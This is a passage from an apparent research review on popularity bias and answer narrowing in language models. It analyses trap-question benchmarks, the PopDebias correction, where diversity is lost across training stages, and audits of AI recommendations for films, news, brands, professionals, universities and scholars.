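The design largely guarantees that figure, because if every wrong option is more popular than the right one, every error is a popular choice, whatever caused it. Even random guessing would produce a strongly negative correlation. On one of the four datasets, Falcon-7B scored near chance, getting 27% of the trap questions right when guessing would get 25%, and its correlation was −0.92. Phi-4 got 73% of the same questions right and had a weaker correlation of −0.75.

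Several other figures in the paper have the same weakness. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose popular wrong answers on 66% of trap questions in a dataset called MuSiQue, but its total error rate was 69% on both the trap and baseline versions. The researchers also tested questions that five models had answered correctly without seeing any options. When these models then failed the trap version, 99.8% of their wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, but the only wrong options in the trap version are more popular ones.

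Average accuracy was 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse control, so models must have answered about as many questions correctly only in the trap as only in the reverse control. About 29% of all trap errors were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse control, but because a similar number of answers changed in the other direction, this doesn't by itself show that famous options drew models away from answers they knew.

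Accuracy is better evidence because the design does not determine it. The table shows the results for seven models on the 874 MuSiQue questions.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Popular trap accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | −0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | +1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | +4.3 |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% | −5.6 |
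| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | −6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | −7.4 |

The stronger models, all from 2024 or 2025, lost about 6 to 7 points, which is more than chance would normally produce with this many questions. The smaller models lost almost nothing, and Gemma-2-9B improved. The researchers suggest that some famous wrong answers are easy to rule out because they don't fit the question, so a small change in accuracy could hide some bias toward famous names. Weaker models also have fewer correct answers to lose.

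Another version of the questions gives a rough estimate of how strongly models prefer popular names. The correct answer is "None of the above", and the wrong options are one very popular name and two unpopular ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the correct answer 11% of the time. The remaining 55% went to the two unpopular names, an average of 27.5% each. The popular name was therefore chosen only about 1.2 times as often as the average unpopular one, a much weaker preference than one would expect from a correlation of −0.88.

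### Correcting for popularity

The same paper proposes a correction called PopDebias, which reduces the probability of each option according to its popularity. With $p_i$ for the model's original probability, $f_i$ for the option's popularity and $b$ for the estimated strength of the bias, the adjusted probability is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{f_i}{\max_j f_j}$$

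The method keeps each weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. A small program estimates $b$ for each question from details such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its first choice. The researchers fit this program using the correct answers to about 10% of the questions, and it needs no correct answers after that.

The paper works through a question whose correct answer is C.

| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Weight with $b = 0.732$ | Adjusted probability |
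|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.268 | 22.1% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.523 | 27.0% |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | 0.722 | 29.8% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.682 | 21.1% |

The model's answer changes from A to C. A last step moves all four probabilities closer to 25%, which lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer.

PopDebias raised average accuracy in the popular trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. Falcon-7B's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 76.2%, although the correction gives it no new knowledge. The trap's design can explain gains this large, because the correct option is always the least popular. A program that picked the option with the fewest page views would get every question right without reading the questions.

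The gain of about 7 points in the baseline version is more informative, but that version also has many obscure correct answers. In two of the four datasets, about half of the correct answers have popularity scores below 0.1, so penalising popular options would help even a model with no popularity bias. In the reverse control, where always picking the least popular option would score 0%, accuracy still rose by 2.5 points, so the correction must do more than favour obscure names. A fairer test would use questions whose correct answers are famous as often as they are obscure.

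PopDebias also needs a fixed list of options, so it does not apply directly to a request such as "Name a tree". For each option, it needs the model's probability, which most commercial services do not provide.

### Fame as a shortcut in comparisons

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models to compare pairs of items on attributes such as river length, building height and city population. An item's fame was independent of whether it was the correct answer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and separately asked the models for the numbers. The models often gave numbers that implied the right answer but chose the wrong item.

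Fame and size usually go together. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is the tallest mountain. To separate the two, the researchers chose comparisons in which the larger item was the more famous one exactly half the time. They also balanced which item came first, which was more closely associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own numbers led to the right answer. All 16 combinations appeared equally often, so order, word association and the model's numbers could not account for an effect of fame.

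They measured each effect with a risk ratio. For fame, this is the model's accuracy when the larger item is more famous divided by its accuracy when the larger item is less famous. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25. At 1.2, a model that was right 50% of the time when the larger item was less famous would be right 60% of the time when it was more famous. The order of the items mattered more, with a ratio of almost 2 for the smallest Qwen model. The influence of the models' own numbers grew with model size, reaching a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models.

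The models seem to treat fame as a sign of size, so fame can lead them to choose the less famous item when the question asks for the smaller one. These ratios do not measure a simple preference for famous names, because half the prompts asked for the smaller item and the effects of always choosing the famous name would cancel out.

Three Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 points more accurate when they reasoned before answering. In the census, though, reasoning made most models' answers more conventional. Reasoning may therefore reduce reliance on shortcuts when a question has a right answer, without making a model's examples less predictable.

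An evaluator could adapt the balanced design to questions with no right answer. The model would choose between two trees that people rate as equally typical but whose page views differ greatly, and it would see each pair in both orders. If it picked the better-known tree clearly more than half the time, neither typicality nor position could explain the preference.

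## Finding where in training the answers narrow

Base models already tend to rank the census panel's favourite answers first, but later training probably strengthens the preference. The best-known explanation is that people who rate answers prefer familiar text. If that is the main cause, most of the narrowing should appear during preference tuning. Researchers can test this using published checkpoints.

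### The typicality-bias account

Zhang and colleagues start from the reward that an answer $y$ to a request $x$ earns in preference tuning. They split it into parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality. The next term represents familiarity. In it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the answer's probability under the model before preference tuning, and $\alpha$ is the weight raters put on familiarity, which is 0 if they ignore it. The paper uses a base model to compute $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The last term is noise that depends only on the request.

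Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty and therefore strong pressure from the reward. The best possible solution is Shapira and colleagues' formula again, with $1/\beta$ in place of their $\beta$:

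$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting the reward into this formula turns the familiarity term into another power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise cancels, since it is the same for every answer to a request. What remains is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

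When answers are equally good, only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so a 2-to-1 preference becomes $2^{6.7}$ to 1, or about 100 to 1. A model that answered *oak* 60% of the time, *maple* 30% and *willow* 10% would then answer *oak* 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.15 would have the same effect on these answers.

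### How good the evidence for the bias is

The 0.57 estimate of $\alpha$ comes from HelpSteer, a public collection of replies that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request with equal correctness ratings. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability got the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance. Using a second base model, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.65. A reply whose probability was one standard deviation above the other reply's was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one whose probability was one standard deviation below.

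These ratings show the preference, but its cause is less certain. Two replies with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and text that is more likely under a base model may also be better written. The same paper reports that, across four more preference datasets and five base models, the preferred reply was the more likely one in roughly 54–62% of pairs. Those pairs weren't matched on correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, so this is weaker evidence about people's preferences.

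The 100-to-1 example shows the direction of the effect, but the size is even harder to estimate. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. In a 200-token reply, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total, which would turn a 2-to-1 preference into only 2.04 to 1. The full 0.57 might apply to a one-word answer, which has only a token or two, but these raters were judging longer replies and may care less about the familiarity of a single word.

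### Narrowing without any taste for the familiar

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the training objective can narrow answers for other reasons. They compare two answers under the same ideal solution:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

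If two answers get the same reward, the last term is zero and their ratio doesn't change. Training that rewards every correct answer equally, as is common in mathematics, will therefore never make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one, however weak the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gives *oak* 60% of the time and *hornbeam* 1%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, *hornbeam* would need a reward 0.41 higher than *oak*'s to become equally likely.

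If two answers start out equally likely, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. A gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, the factor is about $10^{43}$. The source of the gap doesn't matter. A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to short or cheerful words would narrow the answers just as one that gives them to familiar words would. So a sharp narrowing at preference tuning isn't, by itself, evidence of typicality bias.

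*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues for a more fundamental cause, the goal of maximising average reward itself. It argues that the usual explanations, too little exploration or too weak a penalty, are incomplete.

These formulas describe the model that training would produce if it ran perfectly. With $\beta$ at 0.001 and $\alpha$ at 0.57, the exponent would be 571, and a tuned model would always name its most likely tree. Real models' answers vary, so either training stops well short of that point or $\alpha$ is much smaller than 0.57 for short answers. The formulas also don't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

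### The largest step comes with supervised fine-tuning

Parikh asked the checkpoints of three open pipelines the 96 census questions, 20 times each, and counted how often each checkpoint gave the answer most common among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
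| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In each pipeline, the biggest rise comes with supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning adds four to six points in the two OLMo models and subtracts three in Tülu. The variety of each checkpoint's own answers follows the same pattern, with the largest drop at fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowers average entropy from 3.19 bits to 1.35, equivalent to going from nine equally common answers to two and a half. Preference tuning then lowers it only to 1.15.

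The base figures exaggerate the first step, because Parikh let the base models continue the text freely and some of what they wrote wasn't an answer. Parikh also compared the probabilities of just the panel's top six or so answers, which avoids this problem. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the favourite took 44% of their combined probability before fine-tuning and 58% after it, a rise of 14 points instead of 31. This comparison may understate the change, because it ignores every valid answer outside the top six or so, and those may be what fine-tuning removes. The real rise is probably between 14 and 31 points.

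Fine-tuning did not make the panel's favourite rank first more often. The share of categories where it did was 68% both before and after.

### Whether fine-tuning creates favourites or selects them

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by controlling what a model saw in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, all of the form "[topic] is a ...". None of the metaphors was about the five topics they later tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuned model still had a clear favourite comparison for four of the five. It had learned only the form of the metaphors in fine-tuning, so the favourites must have come from the base model.

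They then added a single metaphor for each test topic and trained again. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, that comparison made up only 1–12% of the outputs. The model didn't pick up metaphors about food, such as time as a sandwich, at all, and it still compared time to a river in 48% of its outputs.

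Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That is slightly too strong, because repeating the implausible time metaphor five to seven times did implant it. The experiment also used one small model and about a thousand examples, while commercial developers may use millions. Still, the experiment shows that a model adopts an example much more readily when the example fits an existing preference.

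*Serendipity* is a harder case. When Parikh prompted the 32-billion-parameter OLMo with "Pick a word" about 200 times at each stage, the base model never answered *serendipity*. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14% of responses. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, though in some of them an imaginary tool for picking random words returns it more often than any other word. Fine-tuning seems to have introduced this preference, but it may instead have amplified one too weak to show up in the sample, since zero occurrences in 199 tries is compatible with a true probability of up to about 1.5%.

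Random-number tasks are easier to study because the list of possible answers is short and known. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) tested two open models on 15 such tasks, including dice rolls and prime numbers under 50. Each task was introduced with 100 different openings, from a playful drum roll to a formal "According to my calculations". The base models' choices depended heavily on the opening. One base model favoured 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening hardly mattered, and the answers closely matched those the base model had given after one particular opening.

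To follow the later stages, Samanta and colleagues took the most likely answers that together covered 90% of the probability under that opening, and measured how much probability each checkpoint gave them. In the final model, that probability was about 1.43 times the base level for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability among answers that fine-tuning had already made likely. This pattern did not hold for numbers from 1 to 500, where the list of answers is long.

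This design is weakened by the researchers choosing the matching opening after seeing the fine-tuned answers, because the best of a hundred candidates will look like a good match partly by luck. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 base models with their tuned versions and found that the base model's answers did not predict which number the tuned version would favour. The models avoided round numbers only after tuning. Base models already avoided the ends of the range, choosing them 30–60% as often as the numbers between, and the tuned versions avoided them almost completely.

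Both findings could be true. A base model may favour many different answers, depending on how the question is introduced, and fine-tuning may settle on one of them when no one can predict which. If so, saying that the base model already favoured that answer explains less than it seems to, because it also favoured others.

### The data matter as much as the method

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. Think was trained to write out its reasoning, using examples generated by two other models. Instruct was trained to answer directly, using examples from many sources. RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. The researchers collected 16 outputs per request across 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, code and contested questions of value. They used embeddings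 to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, in points, with the base model set to 100.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended up almost equally narrow, but they lost diversity at different points. Preference tuning looks harmless in Think but seriously damaging in Instruct, so studying only one of them would be misleading.

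Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint rather than the base model, and it raised diversity from 38 points to 62. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't always narrow a model's answers, and here it widened them. The likely reason is that Instruct's data was broader, though the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as whether they contain written-out reasoning.

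Some of the lost diversity was only a variety of errors. A base model that gets a programming problem wrong in ten different ways looks more varied than a model that gets it right. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only correct outputs. On a set of basic programming problems, 38% of the drop in diversity remained, so most of the apparent narrowing was the removal of errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. "Name a tree" is closer to the second case, since nearly every answer is valid once the model has learned to answer.

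In creative writing, RL-Zero kept about 100% of the base model's diversity, but its training isn't a solution because its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Stories by Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons.

Parikh's census has a similar case among large models. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. Its descendant v3.2 did so in only 7, and the two models' most common answers differed in 40. DeepSeek's documentation describes v3.2 as the same model with further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, without a fresh pretraining run. The amount of narrowing can therefore change after pretraining.

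### The case for preference tuning

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) disagrees with most of this and places the loss at preference tuning. Liu took 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and collected ten replies to each question from each of three checkpoints in one pipeline, Zephyr. A program grouped replies whose wording overlapped enough. All ten replies fell into a single group on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference tuning.

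Those percentages are 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200, which is weak evidence that one stage is the cause and another isn't. The average number of groups per question, which uses all the data, fell from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01, so by that measure the two stages contributed about equally. Another of Liu's measurements points more clearly to preference tuning as the cause. The average entropy of the next token fell by 0.12 nats with supervised fine-tuning and by 0.28 with preference tuning. On Tülu 3, however, only 0.5% of questions ended up with a single group, and Liu accepts that the severity depends on the training recipe.

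Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity at each stage of training, using poems by a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered diversity by 24.6 percentage points and preference tuning by 10, though each stage removed about half of what was left. Both comparisons are valid, and a report should give the raw figures so that readers can make either.

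Fortier and colleagues studied the same two model families as the census but found less change between training stages. They sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between replies was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only modestly. The requests with the most uniform replies were also nearly the same at every stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Qiu and colleagues compared different models and found that preference tuning continued to make their content more similar, while many differences in layout and style became pronounced at supervised fine-tuning.

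### How much raters can explain

The table shows preference tuning's share of the total change between the base model and the preference-tuned model, calculated from the figures above.

| Test | Share of the change |
|---|---|
| Parikh, OLMo 3.1 32B, one-word answers | 11% |
| Parikh, OLMo 3 7B, one-word answers | 33% |
| Parikh, Tülu 3 8B, one-word answers | None (slight reversal) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | 6% |
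| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Tülu 3 70B, poems | 29% |
| Liu, Zephyr, number of groups | 49% |

For one-word answers, the figures range from zero to a third. They are probably somewhat low, because base models that fail to answer look more varied than they are, which exaggerates the narrowing at the earlier step. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these models that ratings are the main reason they answer *oak*.

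The shares also don't measure human taste, especially in Olmo 3, whose preference pairs came from other models. Part of each share could come from rewards unrelated to familiarity, as GX-Chen and colleagues' formula allows. Human taste can enter earlier than the table implies, too. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which supplied some of Instruct's fine-tuning examples, had themselves been through preference training, so a model trained on their answers may inherit what raters liked about them. A stage comparison would attribute that influence to supervised fine-tuning.

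Typicality bias also can't create a new favourite. Like a lower temperature, it can only make an existing favourite among equally good answers more dominant. This fits what happened to *serendipity* in OLMo during preference tuning fairly well. The base model never gave the word, so its share should have fallen, and it did, from 14% to 7%. But typicality bias can't explain how the word reached 14% in the first place, or why it is the top answer across the census panel.

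So far, typicality bias looks like a real but secondary amplifier in open models. It could be stronger in commercial assistants, whose developers may put far more effort into preference training, but outsiders can't check this without the checkpoints. Researchers could test for the bias directly in an open model by tuning two copies of the same fine-tuned checkpoint on different sets of preference pairs, equal in size. One set would be ordinary. In the other, the two answers in each pair would be equally likely under the base model, so that familiarity could not affect the choice. If the ordinary set narrowed the answers much more, familiarity would be the likely cause. The formula also predicts that if tuning turns 2-to-1 preferences between equally good answers into 4-to-1 preferences, it should turn 3-to-1 preferences into 9-to-1. With some other source of reward, the ratios would probably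 scatter instead of following this pattern.

### Running a stage comparison

An evaluator needs a model with a published checkpoint from each stage, and should first find out which checkpoint each stage started from. For example, fine-tuning restored diversity in Olmo's Instruct version, but an evaluator who wrongly assumed that this fine-tuning started directly from the base model would have missed the effect.

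The main difficulty is getting the base model to answer. Suppose a base model is given "Name a tree." 100 times. It names a tree 40 times, 24 of them oaks, and otherwise produces further questions or stray text. The fine-tuned model names a tree all 100 times, and 70 are oaks. The share of oaks rises from 24% to 70% of all completions, but only from 60% to 70% of the completions that name a tree. Most of the apparent narrowing therefore comes from the model learning to answer. The evaluator should report the share of valid answers at every stage and compare variety across equal numbers of valid answers.

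The prompt used to get a base model to answer can itself narrow the answers. With the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Fortier and colleagues got varied comparisons from a base model, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the metaphors from Llama's base model compared time to a river, and 85% of those from OLMo's compared it to a thief. A few words can therefore determine whether a base model's answers look varied or look like a finished assistant's. Part of this effect may come from chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text, in which case the base model has already learned from other assistants.

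| Way of getting an answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Plain completion | Many replies are not answers, so variety looks too high |
| A few worked examples first | The examples steer the answers; nature-themed ones led to metaphors about mist, seeds and fog |
| An assistant-style opening | It calls up assistant habits, so variety looks too low |
| Many different openings | Pooling them mixes variety within one opening with differences between openings |
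| Reading off the probabilities of listed answers | Answers missing from the list go uncounted |

No single method is safe, so it is best to use at least two that err in opposite directions. For a category question, a simple pair is the probability reading that Parikh used and a question-and-answer layout with examples from unrelated categories, changed from run to run. The fine-tuned checkpoints should answer both in this layout and in their normal chat format. If a fine-tuned model's answers are much less varied in chat format, the format accounts for part of the narrowing. Qiu and colleagues, like Fortier and colleagues, avoided the difficulty by leaving base models out of their main comparisons between training stages. This is sound, but it means those comparisons can't show how much supervised fine-tuning contributes.

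Evaluators should keep the other settings, including temperature and numerical precision, the same from stage to stage. They should not compare results from a checkpoint run on their own computer with results from a commercial host. The final Nemotron 3.5 Lightning checkpoint had a surprisal of 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it locally at reduced precision and 1.90 bits through a hosted service. That gap is bigger than the one most pipelines showed between supervised fine-tuning and their final stage.

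Testing four checkpoints on 20 categories, with five openings per category and ten runs of each, takes 4,000 short answers. The evaluator should calculate the change between two stages for each category, then resample the categories to get a confidence interval. Categories differ far more from one another than neighbouring stages do, and comparing each category with itself removes most of that variation.

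## Auditing recommendations and judging whether they are fair

Repeated recommendations can harm people in a way that always answering *oak* when asked for a tree does not. Film-makers, estate agents and researchers can lose viewers, clients and citations when a model keeps naming someone else, so auditors have to check who is left out as well as how narrow the answers are. They also need a standard of fairness to call the result unfair. Auditors use several, and some of their disagreements come from the choice of standard rather than from the models.

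### Films and news

In 2024, Lichtenberg and colleagues compared four early language models with conventional recommenders on MovieLens 10M, a collection of 10 million ratings of 10,000 films by 72,000 people. They gave each language model a person's viewing history and asked for ten more films. One conventional system matched people with similar tastes, and another matched films with similar audiences. The researchers measured a film's popularity by its number of ratings and used each person's own history as the baseline.

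The researchers also held back some of each person's ratings and calculated a hit rate, which rises when the suggestions include the held-back films. The table shows their logarithmic popularity scores converted to ratios.

| System | Popularity relative to the person's history | Hit rate for ten films |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 4.3 times | 0.014 |
| Films with similar audiences | 2.6 times | 0.282 |
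| People with similar tastes | 1.9 times | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 times | 0.067 |
| Claude 1 | 1.8 times | 0.057 |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 times | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 times | 0.054 |
| Random films | 0.02 times | 0.001 |

Three of the four language models had less popularity bias than the best conventional system, but their hit rates were at least five times lower. A system can easily achieve low bias by making poor suggestions, as the random films show. The comparison was also uneven, because the conventional systems could use everyone's ratings, while the language models were given only one person's. The figure for random films also implies that people's histories consist mostly of very popular films, so measuring bias against an even spread over the catalogue would have made every system except the random one look extremely biased.

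Audits of conventional recommenders have similar problems. In *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) repeated three studies of whether recommenders serve people with niche tastes worse than others, by suggesting items further above their usual level of popularity. The original studies had found that they do for films and books, but had found no clear difference for music. Daniil and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the evaluation strategy, which includes the choice of items that a system may recommend to each person. The same algorithm, trained on the same data, could show popularity bias under one strategy and none under another. An audit should therefore state which items the system could have recommended.

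A language model can also write the title of the next item instead of choosing from a list. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to do this using about 20 million browsing sessions from Nikkei Online, a Japanese news service whose publisher employed Ishihara at the time. Given the title of the first article in a session, the model had to produce the title of the second. The reference was the article that readers most often opened next. For 193,815 first articles, the readers' choices included 101,026 different titles, while the model's output included only 20,689.

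Entropy fell from 9.15 to 7.17. If the unit is nats, as the size of the figures suggests, this is equivalent to a drop from about 9,400 equally common titles to about 1,300. The paper's Gini-based measure rose only from 0.900 to 0.907, probably because it covers only the titles that appear in each set. The model's figure would be about 0.98 if it were calculated over a list as long as the reference.

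The comparison probably exaggerates the narrowing. When only a few readers started with an article, what they opened next was partly luck, which adds variety to the reference. The model always gave its single most likely title, which removes that kind of variety. Repeating the comparison with only first articles that had many readers would show how much this matters.

Ishihara also tested whether the repeated titles were the popular ones. The model tended to reproduce a title more closely if readers had opened it more often (a correlation of 0.33), and it generated closely reproduced titles more often (0.31). Both correlations are moderate and point towards popularity bias. The title the model generated most often, 25,840 times, had a garbled ending. An auditor who counts different titles should first match them to real articles, because garbled versions of one headline would otherwise inflate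 the count.

### Brands and professionals

Much of the evidence on how often AI models recommend particular companies comes from firms that sell such measurements. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) summarises several of these audits, including some from Żatuchin's own company, Rankfor.AI. In an audit of fifty brands, the average Gini coefficient for shares of recommendations was 0.28. In another, of twelve brands, the correlation between a brand's reputation and how often models recommended it was 0.06. If that figure rests on twelve data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the result is very weak evidence on whether models recommend brands with better reputations more often.

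An audit of 66 brands in twelve European languages found that switching from English to a brand's own language raised recommendations about five times as much for local brands as for global corporations. An English-only audit would therefore understate how often models recommend local brands to local customers. Outsiders cannot check some commercial results. FlyDragon, for example, reported that American estate agents get 8.4% of AI citations on average, but published neither its questions nor its list of agents.

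*Who Gets Named* audits models' recommendations of individual professionals. In July 2026, Żatuchin asked four models to recommend estate agents, car sales staff and insurance brokers in Warsaw, Dublin, Amsterdam, Vilnius and Tallinn. Each model answered each of 120 questions five times with web search on. The models named at least one person in 26% of the 2,400 answers. Grok 4.5 did so in 38% of its answers and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9%.

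Żatuchin had also compiled a list of 939 such professionals from LinkedIn, and only 26 of them were ever named. The Gini coefficient is 0.987 over the whole list and 0.545 over those 26. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.28 for brands unless that audit treated unnamed brands the same way.

The list is also a poor reference because it covered whole countries, while each question asked about one city. Only 16% of the Polish entries mentioned Warsaw. The models named none of the 255 Polish professionals on the list, although they named somebody in 31% of the Polish answers. Żatuchin therefore treats the 26 as a measure of how much the list overlaps with the people the models name. A register of everyone licensed to work in the city would be a better reference, where one exists.

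The names also need checking. Nearly 5% of the sources cited in answers about Warsaw were local businesses in Warsaw, Indiana. In Ireland, almost half of the names that appeared to be people's belonged to firms named after someone. A count that ignored these problems would overstate how often models recommend individuals and could change which country comes first.

The language of the question seems to affect how often models name a person. Nine questions about Vilnius and Tallinn had exact translations, and the models named a person in 37% of the English answers and 16% of the local-language ones. Answers to the same question resemble one another, so the 360 answers contain less information than 360 independent answers would. After correcting for this, Żatuchin got a p-value of 0.074, so the difference could still be due to chance.

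The full set of questions, whose wordings match less closely, shows a more complicated pattern.

| City | Named a person, English question | Named a person, local-language question |
|---|---|---|
| Vilnius | 47% | 19% |
| Tallinn | 38% | 19% |
| Amsterdam | 19% | 2% |
| Warsaw | 29% | 37% |

The gap is unlikely to come mainly from the program that detected names, although it found only about 62% of the known mentions. The program might miss more names in Lithuanian and Polish, where names change their endings within a sentence, but the gap is absent in Polish and large in Dutch, where names don't change this way. Whatever the cause, an audit in English would misrepresent what most people in Amsterdam get.

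Rankfor.AI paid for the study, but some of the results go against its commercial interest. For instance, an earlier analysis of the same data had suggested that a page on an employer's website helps a person get named. Żatuchin withdrew that claim after finding that a mistake in classifying websites had produced the effect.

### Universities

In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Shailya, Mishra and colleagues invented 360 students, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. For each student, they asked three small open models to recommend three universities where the student would have a good chance of admission, and repeated the request ten times. They compared the recommendations with QS's 2024 ranking of 1,503 universities. Gemma's recommendations covered 17% of the countries in the ranking, and Llama 3.1's covered 48%.

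American and British universities received 52% to 80% of the recommendations, depending on the model. They make up 19% of the QS list, so they were recommended 2.7 to 4.2 times as often as they would be if recommendations were spread evenly across the list. Some of this imbalance may be reasonable, since students often want a highly ranked university, but the list includes hundreds of universities in other countries.

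The researchers' own geographical score gives much stranger results. For each country, they took the fraction of its universities that a model named at least once, divided it by the country's share of the worldwide list, and capped the result at 1. They treat any score below 1 as under-representation. Gemma named 10.7% of American universities, which make up 13.1% of the list, so the United States scores 0.81 and appears under-represented. A country with two listed universities scores 1 if the model names either of them.

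This happens because the score ignores how often the model names each university. Comparing a country's share of recommendations with its share of the list is simpler and answers the question better. The final score also combines this figure with the ranks of the recommended universities within their country. As a result, India gets zero for Llama, although Llama named one of the 46 Indian universities on the list.

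The invented students also make it possible to test whether a model treats different users fairly. Shailya and colleagues scored how well the recommended programmes matched each student's interests. Gemma's average was 0.51 for male students, 0.45 for female students and 0.35 for transgender students. Llama and Mistral also gave male students the best matches. Richer students got more prestigious suggestions than poorer ones. The reputation score for Mistral's suggestions fell from 0.96 for the richest class to 0.57 for the poorest.

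The gender gap is harder to defend than the class gap, because a student's gender has no bearing on which programme suits an interest in engineering. A student with little money, by contrast, may want somewhere cheaper, although scholarships weaken that justification.

### Scholars and papers

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and GLM, a Chinese model, for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. They compared the answers with lists that experts had compiled, partly from citation counts. The recommendations were often wrong, with a precision of 20% for Claude, 15% for ChatGPT and 3% for GLM. Even so, the recommended scholars did not differ significantly from those on the expert lists in their mix of gender, race and country.

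That finding is weaker than it sounds. If one list of 50 names included five women and another included ten, the difference would not be statistically significant, so the test could miss a doubling in the number of women. The researchers also inferred race from names, and different programs for doing this often disagreed.

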